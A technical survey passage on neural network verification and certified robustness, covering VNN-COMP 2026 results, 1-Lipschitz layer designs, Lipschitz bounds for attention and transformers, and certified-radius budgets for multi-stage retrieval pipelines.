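VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second, deciding 3,108 problems with no incorrect results.

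The total of 94% is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern two tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each. Their inputs are 30 numbers that a language model computed from a sentence, and the proofs do not cover that language model. The results for α,β-CROWN on individual sets of problems are more informative:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
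| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Kaulen's certified classifiers | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The collision-avoidance problems once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. The number of weights predicts difficulty poorly. The transformers have only two or three layers and roughly 2,000 times fewer weights than VGG-16, yet more than a third of their problems remained undecided at an l-infinity radius of 1/255. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, while the organisers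 of the transformer set removed the images whose robustness a basic CROWN-like method could already prove. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets have a similar filter, and Kaulen chose many hard cases for the last set.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues do not explain how it proved so many more than α,β-CROWN, which proved 123. Almost none of the properties in that set are known to be false, so the set would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, so its score here is weak evidence that verifiers can handle these transformers.

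SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how much branching contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total, though the filtered sets exaggerate this difference and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties to α,β-CROWN's 121. It did much worse, 28 to 96, on a set that includes networks rewritten to make stable neurons unstable without changing any output. As with the product bound, an enclosure's tightness depends on which of several equivalent networks one analyses.

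Even a correct algorithm can give a guarantee that the running software does not quite satisfy, because many verifiers are designed for exact real arithmetic, while computers round at every step. Ladner and colleagues checked each claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that results very close to a decision boundary may still change with the order of arithmetic operations.

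Some of the competition's problems join two models into one network for verification. In one set, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and refuting twelve. In another set, a generator produces the camera view for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. That pair has four inputs, and nine tools decided all 60 problems. Joining the models lets the verifier trace bounds through both networks back to those few inputs, without first enclosing the intermediate image in a box.

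## Networks built to keep the product small

The methods so far bound networks that are already trained. Another option is to design the layers so that even the simplest bound, the product of their Lipschitz constants, is small. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth. Brau and colleagues call this by far the most common design among networks built for certification. Certifying an input then requires no solver. A single ordinary run of the network gives the margin, and with L = 1 the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

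Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm would give a bound of 1, but it may leave a network of little use because some directions can shrink at every layer. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.1) has spectral norm 1, and ten such layers in a row shrink the second coordinate by a factor of ten billion. The network becomes almost flat in that direction, and its margins and certified radii shrink too. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, are a better choice because they preserve the length of every vector. They satisfy WᵀW = I, and all their singular values are 1. Because they stretch every direction equally, a chain of them also avoids the misalignment that loosens the product bound in ordinary networks.

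### From free numbers to an orthogonal matrix

Gradient descent adjusts every weight a little at each step, and almost any such adjustment destroys orthogonality. The Cayley transform gets around this. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix θ, and the layer computes its weights from θ:

A = θ − θᵀ,

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The first line makes A skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then vᵀAv = 0 for every vector v, so vᵀ(I + A)v = ‖v‖². Therefore I + A cannot map a nonzero vector to zero, so the inverse in the second line always exists.

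Transposing W exchanges I + A and I − A, which gives

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹ (I + A)(I − A) (I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute because their product is I − A² in either order. Swapping them puts each next to its inverse, so the expression reduces to I.

If θ = [7, 3; 2.5, −4], the diagonal entries cancel in θ − θᵀ, leaving A = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0]. The formula then gives W = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6], a rotation by about 53 degrees. Any other θ also gives an orthogonal matrix, so training can proceed as usual. The transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, though. W + I equals 2(I + A)⁻¹, which is always invertible, so W can approach the half-turn −I but cannot equal it.

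The matrix exponential is an alternative to the Cayley transform:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal for skew-symmetric A because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. For the A above, it is a rotation by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. But a program has to stop the series somewhere. Stopping after A²/2 here gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by about 0.8%, and 20 such layers lengthen it by 17%. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, raise this problem for SOC, a convolutional layer based on the series. Béthune and colleagues had already noted that SOC layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

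The layer that Lai and colleagues propose instead, BRO, needs no series. It computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

from an unrestricted matrix V that has fewer columns than rows. This reverses every vector that is a combination of V's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to them alone. If V were square and invertible, W would be −I whatever its entries, and the layer could learn nothing. W is also always symmetric, so one BRO layer cannot perform the 53-degree rotation, although two reflections in a row can.

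Convolutions need an extra step, because making a filter's weights orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. Cayley and BRO layers make each of these matrices orthogonal and then transform back. Each layer therefore has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, with complex numbers in between, even after training.

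### In the loss, the weights or the optimiser

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where each one imposes the constraint. *Parseval Networks* puts it in the loss, as a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I. A gradient step of the right size on this penalty changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, successive steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Running many steps after every weight update would take too long, so practitioners run only a few, and the matrix is only approximately orthogonal. A sound certificate must therefore use proven upper bounds on the trained layers' norms instead of assuming they equal 1. LiResNet, an image classifier from 2023, also uses the loss, penalising the product of its blocks' estimated Lipschitz constants.

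Parameterisation methods such as Cayley, SOC and BRO build the constraint into the formula for the weights. The constraint then holds throughout training, provided the arithmetic is exact and no series is truncated. But each training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it for every layer.

We can also train W directly and change the optimiser. We start from an orthogonal W and, at each step, remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. The rest corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix, and we multiply W by the exponential of a small multiple of that matrix. This exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so W stays on the manifold of orthogonal matrices.

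In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made this fast enough for networks with billions of weights by taking advantage of how small each update is. If the update matrix A has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, they stop the exponential series after A²/2, and the resulting factor changes no vector's length by more than about one part in five million. These errors would still build up, so once per pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

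Brau and colleagues know of no comparable optimiser for convolutional filters, and LipNeXt does without such filters. Its layers shift some channels of the image by one pixel left, right, up or down, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. When they removed the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

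### What ReLU loses

Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of the gradient, but the ReLUs between them may not, because a neuron that is off passes no gradient back. The earlier network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is an example. To make each layer 1-Lipschitz, we divide both weight matrices by their spectral norm, √2, and the network then computes |x|/2. The product bound is 1 but the true constant is 1/2, so the network uses only half of the permitted slope and gets only half of the possible margin. More layers do not help, since ReLU layers with this limit on their norms cannot represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length, a result by Anil and co-workers that Brau and colleagues cite.

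Anil and co-workers proposed a different activation, GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, returns the larger number and then the smaller. At any given input, sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's norm. A network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly while every layer has Lipschitz constant 1. The first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2.

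They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function to any accuracy. The proof constrains the weights in the l-infinity norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to the l2 norm, which most of these certificates use.

LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of its inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Taking the absolute value of half instead would be equivalent to applying MaxMin between two fixed rotations. The choice made little difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 85.0% with this activation and 84.4% with MaxMin.

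### Layers derived from the semidefinite inequality

A skip connection can also repair the loss, and it allows ReLU to stay. The SLL layer, by Araujo and co-workers, computes

x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose jth entry is the sum of the absolute values in row j of θᵀθ. The proof that its constant is at most 1 uses the same constraint on each neuron as LipSDP. Let two inputs differ by z, so that the numbers entering the ReLUs differ by p = θᵀz, and let q be the difference between the numbers coming out. The squared length of the output change is

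‖z‖² − 4 qᵀD⁻¹p + 4 qᵀD⁻¹(θᵀθ)D⁻¹q.

The row sums in D are large enough that replacing θᵀθ with D can never lower the last term. The expression is therefore at most

‖z‖² − 4 Σ q_j (p_j − q_j) / D_j.

The inequality q_j (p_j − q_j) ≥ 0 holds for every neuron, so the output change is never longer than z. LipSDP uses a solver to find the weights on these constraints, whereas here a formula gives them.

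With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. A stack of plain 1-Lipschitz ReLU layers cannot compute this function. Murari and co-workers proved that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. Whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores, seems to be an open question.

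The Sandwich layer, by Wang and Manchester, also satisfies the LipSDP conditions by construction. It has a weight matrix on each side of the activation, and an extended Cayley transform produces both matrices at once, so the constraint applies to the layer as a whole, not to each matrix separately.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz network is easy to certify, but ordinary training gives it small margins and therefore small certified radii. One remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that this score has to exceed the others by more than that amount. A small Lipschitz constant also limits the range of functions the network can represent, and Lai and colleagues argue that the network therefore cannot have a large margin on every training example. Their loss function gives less weight to examples that already have a large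 margin, which leaves more capacity for the others. It raised the certified robust accuracy of BRONet, their classifier built from BRO layers, from 36.4% to 37.6% on ImageNet.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with all radii in l2 and pixel values between 0 and 1. "Extra images" means the training set included synthetic images from a diffusion model. AOL is an older design that rescales the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

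| Network | Weights | Extra images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
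| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL shows the trade-off most clearly. Among the networks trained without extra images, it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and the lowest ordinary accuracy. Increasing network size alone does not remove the trade-off. Going from 64 to 256 million weights raised LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Extra images helped BRONet far more than any change of layer did, but adding more may not help indefinitely. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

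These radii are small. A certificate at 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness steps in one of the 3,072 values, but only 0.65 of a step if every value changes by the same amount. If l-infinity is the threat that matters, the figures also compare poorly with those of networks trained for it. An l2 ball needs a radius of about 0.43, slightly more than 108/255, to contain every change of up to 2/255 per value. The best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of the test images at 108/255, whereas Kaulen's interval-trained network certified 66.0% at 2/255 in l-infinity, though with lower ordinary accuracy and a much slower verifier.

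On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii:

| Network | Weights | Extra images | Trained for 36/255: accuracy | Certified | Trained for 1: accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
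| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The unconstrained ResNet-50, from 2015, has about 25 million weights and classifies roughly 76% of ImageNet images correctly. LipNeXt has 80 times as many weights and classifies 57.0% correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet that is more than 20 times smaller but was trained on two million extra images. The gain at radius 1 is larger, but that radius still covers only small changes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is about two thirds of a brightness step per value.

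Adding layers no longer inflates the bound, but it adds little accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues quadrupled the depth from 32 to 128 layers, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%.

LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which saves time but makes the layers' Lipschitz constants depend on rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes rounding as a known source of false certificates.

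### Why attention has no finite constant

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from comparing the token with each of the others. In the simplest case, each token is a single number x_i, and the score of token i against token j is the product x_i · x_j. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

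Suppose there are three tokens with values 0, 10 and −10. All of the first token's scores are zero, so its three weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1. The weights shift towards the token with value 10, and the output rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. If the other two tokens are r and −r, the slope of the output at zero is 1/3 + 2r²/3, which is 67 for r = 10 and about 6,667 for r = 100. This slope grows without limit as r increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

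The softmax is not to blame. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that its constant is exactly 1/2 in every norm from l1 to l-infinity. If the softmax outputs are s₁, s₂, …, the absolute values in row i of its Jacobian add up to

s_i(1 − s_i) + s_i · (sum of the other outputs) = 2s_i(1 − s_i),

which is at most 1/2 and reaches that value when s_i = 1/2. This settles l-infinity. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the columns give the same limit for l1, and a standard inequality extends it to the norms in between. In l2 the slope approaches 1/2 but never quite reaches it if there are more than two scores.

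Many earlier papers used 1 as the softmax's Lipschitz constant, which is valid but twice the correct value of 1/2. Nair also found one that used 1/4, which is too small and would give false certificates. Replacing 1 with 1/2 makes any bound that includes the constant as a factor once per attention layer 2¹² = 4,096 times smaller for a 12-layer model. The attention layer as a whole still has no global Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies inputs together to compute the scores and then multiplies the softmax's output by the inputs again.

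### Local bounds for attention

On a bounded region, attention does have a finite gain. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, quote a bound by Castin and co-workers for attention with a single head. If there are n tokens, each of length at most r, the l2 constant is at most

√3 · ‖W_v‖ · √( ‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n ).

Here W_v is the matrix that the layer applies to the tokens before averaging them, and A combines the two matrices that produce the scores. With both norms equal to 1, the formula gives:

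| Tokens (n) | Maximum length (r) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,468 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 34,642 |

The bound grows roughly with the square of the tokens' length r and the square root of their number n. Meyer and colleagues report that the true constant also grows with √n, up to a sequence length that depends on r and the weights. Another bound does not depend on n but is exponential in r². With the same weights, it is about 30 for r = 1 and about 2 × 10⁸⁹ for r = 10.

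Meyer and colleagues regard the restriction to a bounded region as mild, since a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. That is true of the first layer, but each later layer needs its own bound r, which has to cover everything the earlier layers can produce. Most transformers limit r with layer normalisation, which rescales every token to a standard size. But the sensitivity of this rescaling grows without bound as the numbers in a token become nearly equal.

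Several designs replace the dot product in attention. One uses the negative squared distance between tokens as the score, and Luo and colleagues note that its bound depends on the sequence length but not on the magnitude of the input. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, divides the vectors by their lengths before comparing them. This division is unstable for vectors near zero unless a small constant is added to the denominator. The official code sets that constant to zero, which may leave the model without a finite bound.

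### Averaging instead of adding

A transformer also has a skip connection around every block, and the ordinary rule for these, 1 + Lip(h), grows exponentially with depth. Large and co-workers replaced the sum with a weighted average. In a network with N such connections, each computes

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · h(x).

If h has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the average, and the bound for the whole network stays at 1 at any depth. If every h has constant K, the bound for a network of N blocks is (1 + (K − 1)/N)^N, which is at most e^(K−1). With 20 blocks and K = 2, this bound is about 2.65, whereas ordinary skip connections would give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

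They also changed attention to divide the scores by the dimension d of the vectors being compared, instead of the usual √d. Attention then has Lipschitz constant 1 as long as its inputs have size 1, where a token's size is the root mean square of its entries.

### A language model with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used both changes to train language models. They removed layer normalisation and instead limited every weight matrix to a chosen maximum norm after each training step. Training with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, gave lower Lipschitz bounds than training with the widely used AdamW at equal performance.

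The constraint did not visibly hurt performance on a small task, predicting Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though that baseline may not have been well tuned.

Ordinary internet text was much harder. The models in the next table have 145 million weights, and accuracy is the share of next tokens they predict correctly.

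| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no constraint | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Norms limited to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

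The model with a bound of 10 gets little more than half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline takes a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A bound that large makes the certified radius too small to be meaningful, whatever the margin.

Even the bound of 10 allows the output to move by up to 20 when one token replaces another. The bound applies to changes in the vectors that represent tokens, and because these have size at most 1, replacing one with another can be a change of up to 2. Newhouse and colleagues report that the method behind the first and last of the constrained models lets norms exceed the limit by around 10%, so a certificate would have to use upper bounds on the final norms.

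The jump from 10 to 10²⁶⁴ comes mostly from attention. Its bound in these models is the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where q and k are the vectors the layer compares and v holds the values it averages. All three grow with the size of the layer's input, so the bound grows with the square of that size. The models have no layer normalisation, so Newhouse and colleagues have to bound the size from the weights alone. A two-layer network follows each attention layer, and with norms of 16 it can enlarge a token up to 16 × 16 / 1.1289 ≈ 227 times. Averaging over the model's 24 skip connections reduces this to (23 + 227)/24, or about 10. Twelve such networks can therefore raise the size bound more than a trillionfold, even without any growth from attention.

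On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation anywhere in the model was 160. This is good evidence that the assumed growth in activation size is far too pessimistic for ordinary text, and Newhouse and colleagues take it as a sign that the Lipschitz bound may be loose.

However, small activations do not imply low sensitivity. The function sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The batch also contained no inputs chosen to cause large activations, so 160 is not a proven limit. Even if it were, each attention layer's bound could still contain a factor of 160² = 25,600, or about 1,070 after averaging, and over 12 layers the factors of 1,070 would multiply to about 10³⁶. The comparison with the baseline's 148,480 is even less informative about sensitivity, because the baseline rescales its activations between layers. In practice, small activations may allow training and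 inference with faster, less precise arithmetic.

Much smaller image classifiers in the same work provide some evidence that a smaller bound goes with real robustness. Two of them were both 45% accurate on CIFAR-10 but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the smaller bound kept its accuracy under larger adversarial perturbations. Nobody has shown the same for a language model accurate enough to be useful.

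*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers that each take a step of gradient descent. With a suitable step size, such a layer has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to the token it updates, if the other tokens stay fixed. Its constant with respect to the other tokens is finite but need not be 1. The range of suitable step sizes depends on the region the inputs come from, so each layer needs its own range, based on what the previous layers can output. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they considered Lipschitz constraints in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

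## Passing a certificate from one model to the next

Suppose an encoder with gain L turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier takes that list as input. For one particular image, the classifier has a certified radius r around the encoder's output. If the image changes by less than r / L, the encoder's output changes by less than L × (r / L) = r, so the classifier's decision stays the same. The pair therefore has a certified radius of r / L around that image. With L = 4 and r = 0.2, this radius is 0.05.

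The encoder needs a Lipschitz bound L, but the classifier's certified radius r can come from any sound method, such as branch and bound. The pair then has certified radius r / L. If r comes from the margin formula, then r = M / (√2 · K), where M is the margin and K is the classifier's Lipschitz bound, and r / L equals the radius given by the product bound K · L. A verifier that proves a larger r increases the pair's radius by the same factor. An orthogonal encoder has L = 1, so the pair's radius is r.

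The order of the models affects the certified radius. If a classifier with a radius of 0.2 takes the image directly as input and passes on only its label, the whole chain keeps that radius. If the classifier comes after the encoder, the radius is 0.05. A downstream model's certificate guarantees nothing about the image unless everything before that model has a finite gain.

### A budget for the whole chain

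In a longer chain, any stage can be the weak point. Let m_i be the input margin of stage i, the largest input change for which we have proved its gain L_i. If the stage makes a decision, we have also proved that changes up to this size leave the decision the same. The input margin is a distance between inputs, while the margin M is a gap between scores.

A perturbation of size ε reaches stage 2 with a size of at most L_1 · ε, stage 3 with at most L_1 · L_2 · ε, and so on. Stage i is safe as long as this size is below m_i. Dividing by the gains and requiring safety at every stage gives the budget

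B = the smallest value of m_i / (L_1 · L_2 ⋯ L_{i−1}) over all stages i.

No perturbation smaller than B can change the final decision. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives this formula for systems built around a language model and notes that no larger budget can be proved from the same gains and input margins.

Take three stages with input margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, where the first two have gains of 5 and 3 and the third makes the final decision:

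| Stage | Input margin | Product of earlier gains | Limit on ε | Limit if the first gain is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The budget is 0.04, set by the stage with the lowest limit. Here that is stage 3, even though it has the largest input margin. Cutting the first gain from 5 to 2 raises the budget to 0.1.

Cutting the second gain from 3 to 1.2 would also give a budget of 0.1. Cutting it further would not help, because stage 2's limit is 0.1 regardless of its gain. Reducing the first gain raises the limits of both later stages. At a first gain of 1, the budget reaches 0.2, and stage 1's input margin then prevents any further increase.

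### Staying inside each region

If a stage's gain is a local bound, its input margin must also keep every perturbed input inside the bound's region, even if the stage makes no decision. Suppose stage 1 has a gain of 5, stage 2's gain of 3 holds only within 0.5 of its original input, and stage 3 has an input margin of 2. The correct budget is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Stage 3's margin alone would give 2 / 15 ≈ 0.133, but a perturbation of 0.12 can move stage 2's input by 0.6, which is outside the region, and the gain there might be 300.

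If the region is a box, the input margin is the distance from the original value to the nearest side. A bound proved for values between −1 and 1 gives an input margin of 0.1 when the original value is 0.9.

Koomullil's definition of a certified stage, taken literally, is too strong. It requires the decision to be the same for any two inputs closer together than the margin. We can get from any embedding to any other in steps shorter than the margin, so only a stage that makes the same decision for every input would qualify. The composition theorem avoids this problem by measuring distances from one fixed input.

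Choosing the regions takes some trial and error, because a larger ε requires larger regions, on which the gains may be higher. One can fix ε, enclose the first stage's possible outputs, bound the second stage's gain on that enclosure, and repeat for each later stage. To cover many regions, Mangal and colleagues sketch a method that repeats their analysis of a generator and a classifier for many boxes of generator inputs, then adds up the probabilities of the boxes on which the classifier's bound is low enough. The result describes how likely the bound is to hold for randomly generated inputs, so it doesn't guarantee the bound for every input.

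### Labels, retrieved documents and generated tokens

Some stages output a discrete choice. Such a stage has no finite Lipschitz constant overall, but its output doesn't change within its input margin, so its gain there is zero. Beyond the margin, the output can change to any other choice.

A zero gain removes all later stages from the budget, because they receive the same input as before. If stage 2 in the example above passed on only a label, the budget would rise from 0.04 to 0.1. Koomullil calls it folklore that pipelines with strong discrete gates are more stable than long continuous ones. Whether this holds depends on how close the input is to the gate's boundary. If stage 2's input margin were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the budget would be 0.1 / 5 = 0.02, lower than without the gate.

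For a threshold, the input margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. For a retriever that returns the k documents most similar to a query, it is usually half the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest similarities. This holds when the query and documents are vectors of length 1 and their similarity is the inner product, because moving the query vector by δ then changes each similarity by at most ‖δ‖. One document's similarity can fall by this much while another's rises by the same amount, so the set of k documents can't change while ‖δ‖ is below half the gap. If the two similarities are 0.80 and 0.74, the input margin is 0.03.

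The bound is tighter if the documents resemble each other, because the gap between their similarities to the query changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the distance between the two document vectors. If the documents in this example have a similarity of 0.92 to each other, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4 apart and cannot swap places until the query moves by 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15. The input margin is the smallest such value over all pairs of one returned and one unreturned document.

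Rewording a query often changes the retrieved set. Koomullil had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases for each of 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and had three other models check that the meaning was the same. The top ten documents changed for 81% of the paraphrases with one encoder and 85% with another. With passages of about 110 tokens as queries instead, the figures were 63% and 73%. The old and new sets still shared many documents (73% on average for the short questions with the stronger encoder), but the gain is zero only if the sets are identical.

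A language model that always picks the highest-scoring next token makes a discrete choice at every step. Each choice has its own certified radius around the prompt, provided the earlier tokens stay the same, so the whole text is guaranteed to stay the same only within the smallest of these radii. If three tokens have radii of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03, a perturbation of 0.02 may change the second token. If it does, the third token's certificate no longer applies, because it holds only for the original second token. A model that samples its tokens at random can produce different texts even from identical prompts, so a certificate would have to fix the random numbers or cover the probabilities instead.

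### Inputs that bypass a stage

A discrete stage protects later stages only if they receive nothing else that depends on the input. In a typical retrieval pipeline, the language model reads both the user's question and the retrieved documents, so an edit to the question can change the answer even if the same documents are retrieved.

To include this bypass in the budget, we treat the documents and the question together as the retriever's output. Within the retriever's input margin, the documents do not change, but the question passes through with gain 1. The whole stage therefore has gain 1, and the language model's input margin again limits the budget. If the retriever has an input margin of 0.1 and the language model has one of 0.01 for changes to the question, the budget is 0.01. Without the bypass, it would be 0.1.

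A confidence score sent with a label has the same effect, and so does a conversation history that every model in the system can read.

### Koomullil's retrieval example

Koomullil, of Ascendr, Inc., works through a seven-stage retrieval pipeline with illustrative numbers. The gains are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the input margins are 0.12, 50, 3, 0.08, 0.77, 1 and 1. Because the second stage has gain zero, the later stages do not limit the budget, including the fourth, whose margin is only 0.08. The budget is therefore the smaller of 0.12 / 1 and 50 / 1, which is 0.12. Koomullil concludes that rewording the query cannot change the content of the answer if it moves the query's embedding by less than 0.12.

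Lean has checked the theorem for two stages. For n stages, the theorem and the budget formula have a written proof by induction, which Koomullil labels "specified" rather than "compiled". The induction is short and there is little reason to doubt it, but the numbers that go into the formula are a bigger concern.

The main gap is that the guarantee is about embedding distance, whereas users and attackers change text. Koomullil covers text by listing a finite set of rewordings in advance, computing the embedding of each and recording the largest distance from the original. This doesn't cover edits that aren't on the list. Covering all edits would require a Lipschitz bound for the encoder with respect to some distance between texts, which Koomullil treats as a separate assumption. A list is unlikely to come close to covering them all. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness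 Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count up to 33,742 texts within one character edit of one sentence from a set of film reviews, compared with 25 paraphrases per question in Koomullil's experiment.

The figure of 0.12 is also a problem, because Koomullil sets the embedding stage's input margin to the largest distance the embedding moved over the list. An input margin should be the distance the embedding can move before a decision changes. Suppose the same rewordings move one encoder's output by 0.05 and another's by 0.30, and the retriever has an input margin of 0.1. Only the first encoder is safe, yet this definition would give the second a larger budget. Koomullil makes the sound comparison, between the measured movement and the retriever's input margin, in a separate theorem about similarity thresholds.

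Embedding distance can also be a poor measure of meaning. With the stronger encoder, about 70% of the short questions had at least one meaning-changing edit, such as a negation, that was no further from the original than the most distant paraphrase. A retriever certified for all the paraphrases of such a question would also have to return the same documents for the edited question, despite its different meaning. None of the 64 cases with longer passages had a meaning-changing edit this close to the original.

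Some stages take text as input and have no distance defined on it. Koomullil treats them as discrete gates and assigns them a gain of zero. This is valid only with a proof that the gate's output stays the same for every edit under consideration. Without that proof, assigning a gain of zero assumes the conclusion, and it also removes every later stage from the budget.

The Lean proof for the embedding stage has a flaw of its own. It assumes as an axiom that ⟨u − v, w⟩ = ⟨u, w⟩ − ⟨v, w⟩ for lists of any length, even though subtraction stops at the end of the shorter list. If v is empty, then u − v is also empty, and the axiom implies that ⟨u, w⟩ = 2⟨v, w⟩ for every u. All lists would then have the same inner product with w, which is false, and Lean can prove anything from a false axiom. The bound itself is correct for vectors of equal length, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two-stage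 composition proof doesn't use this axiom.

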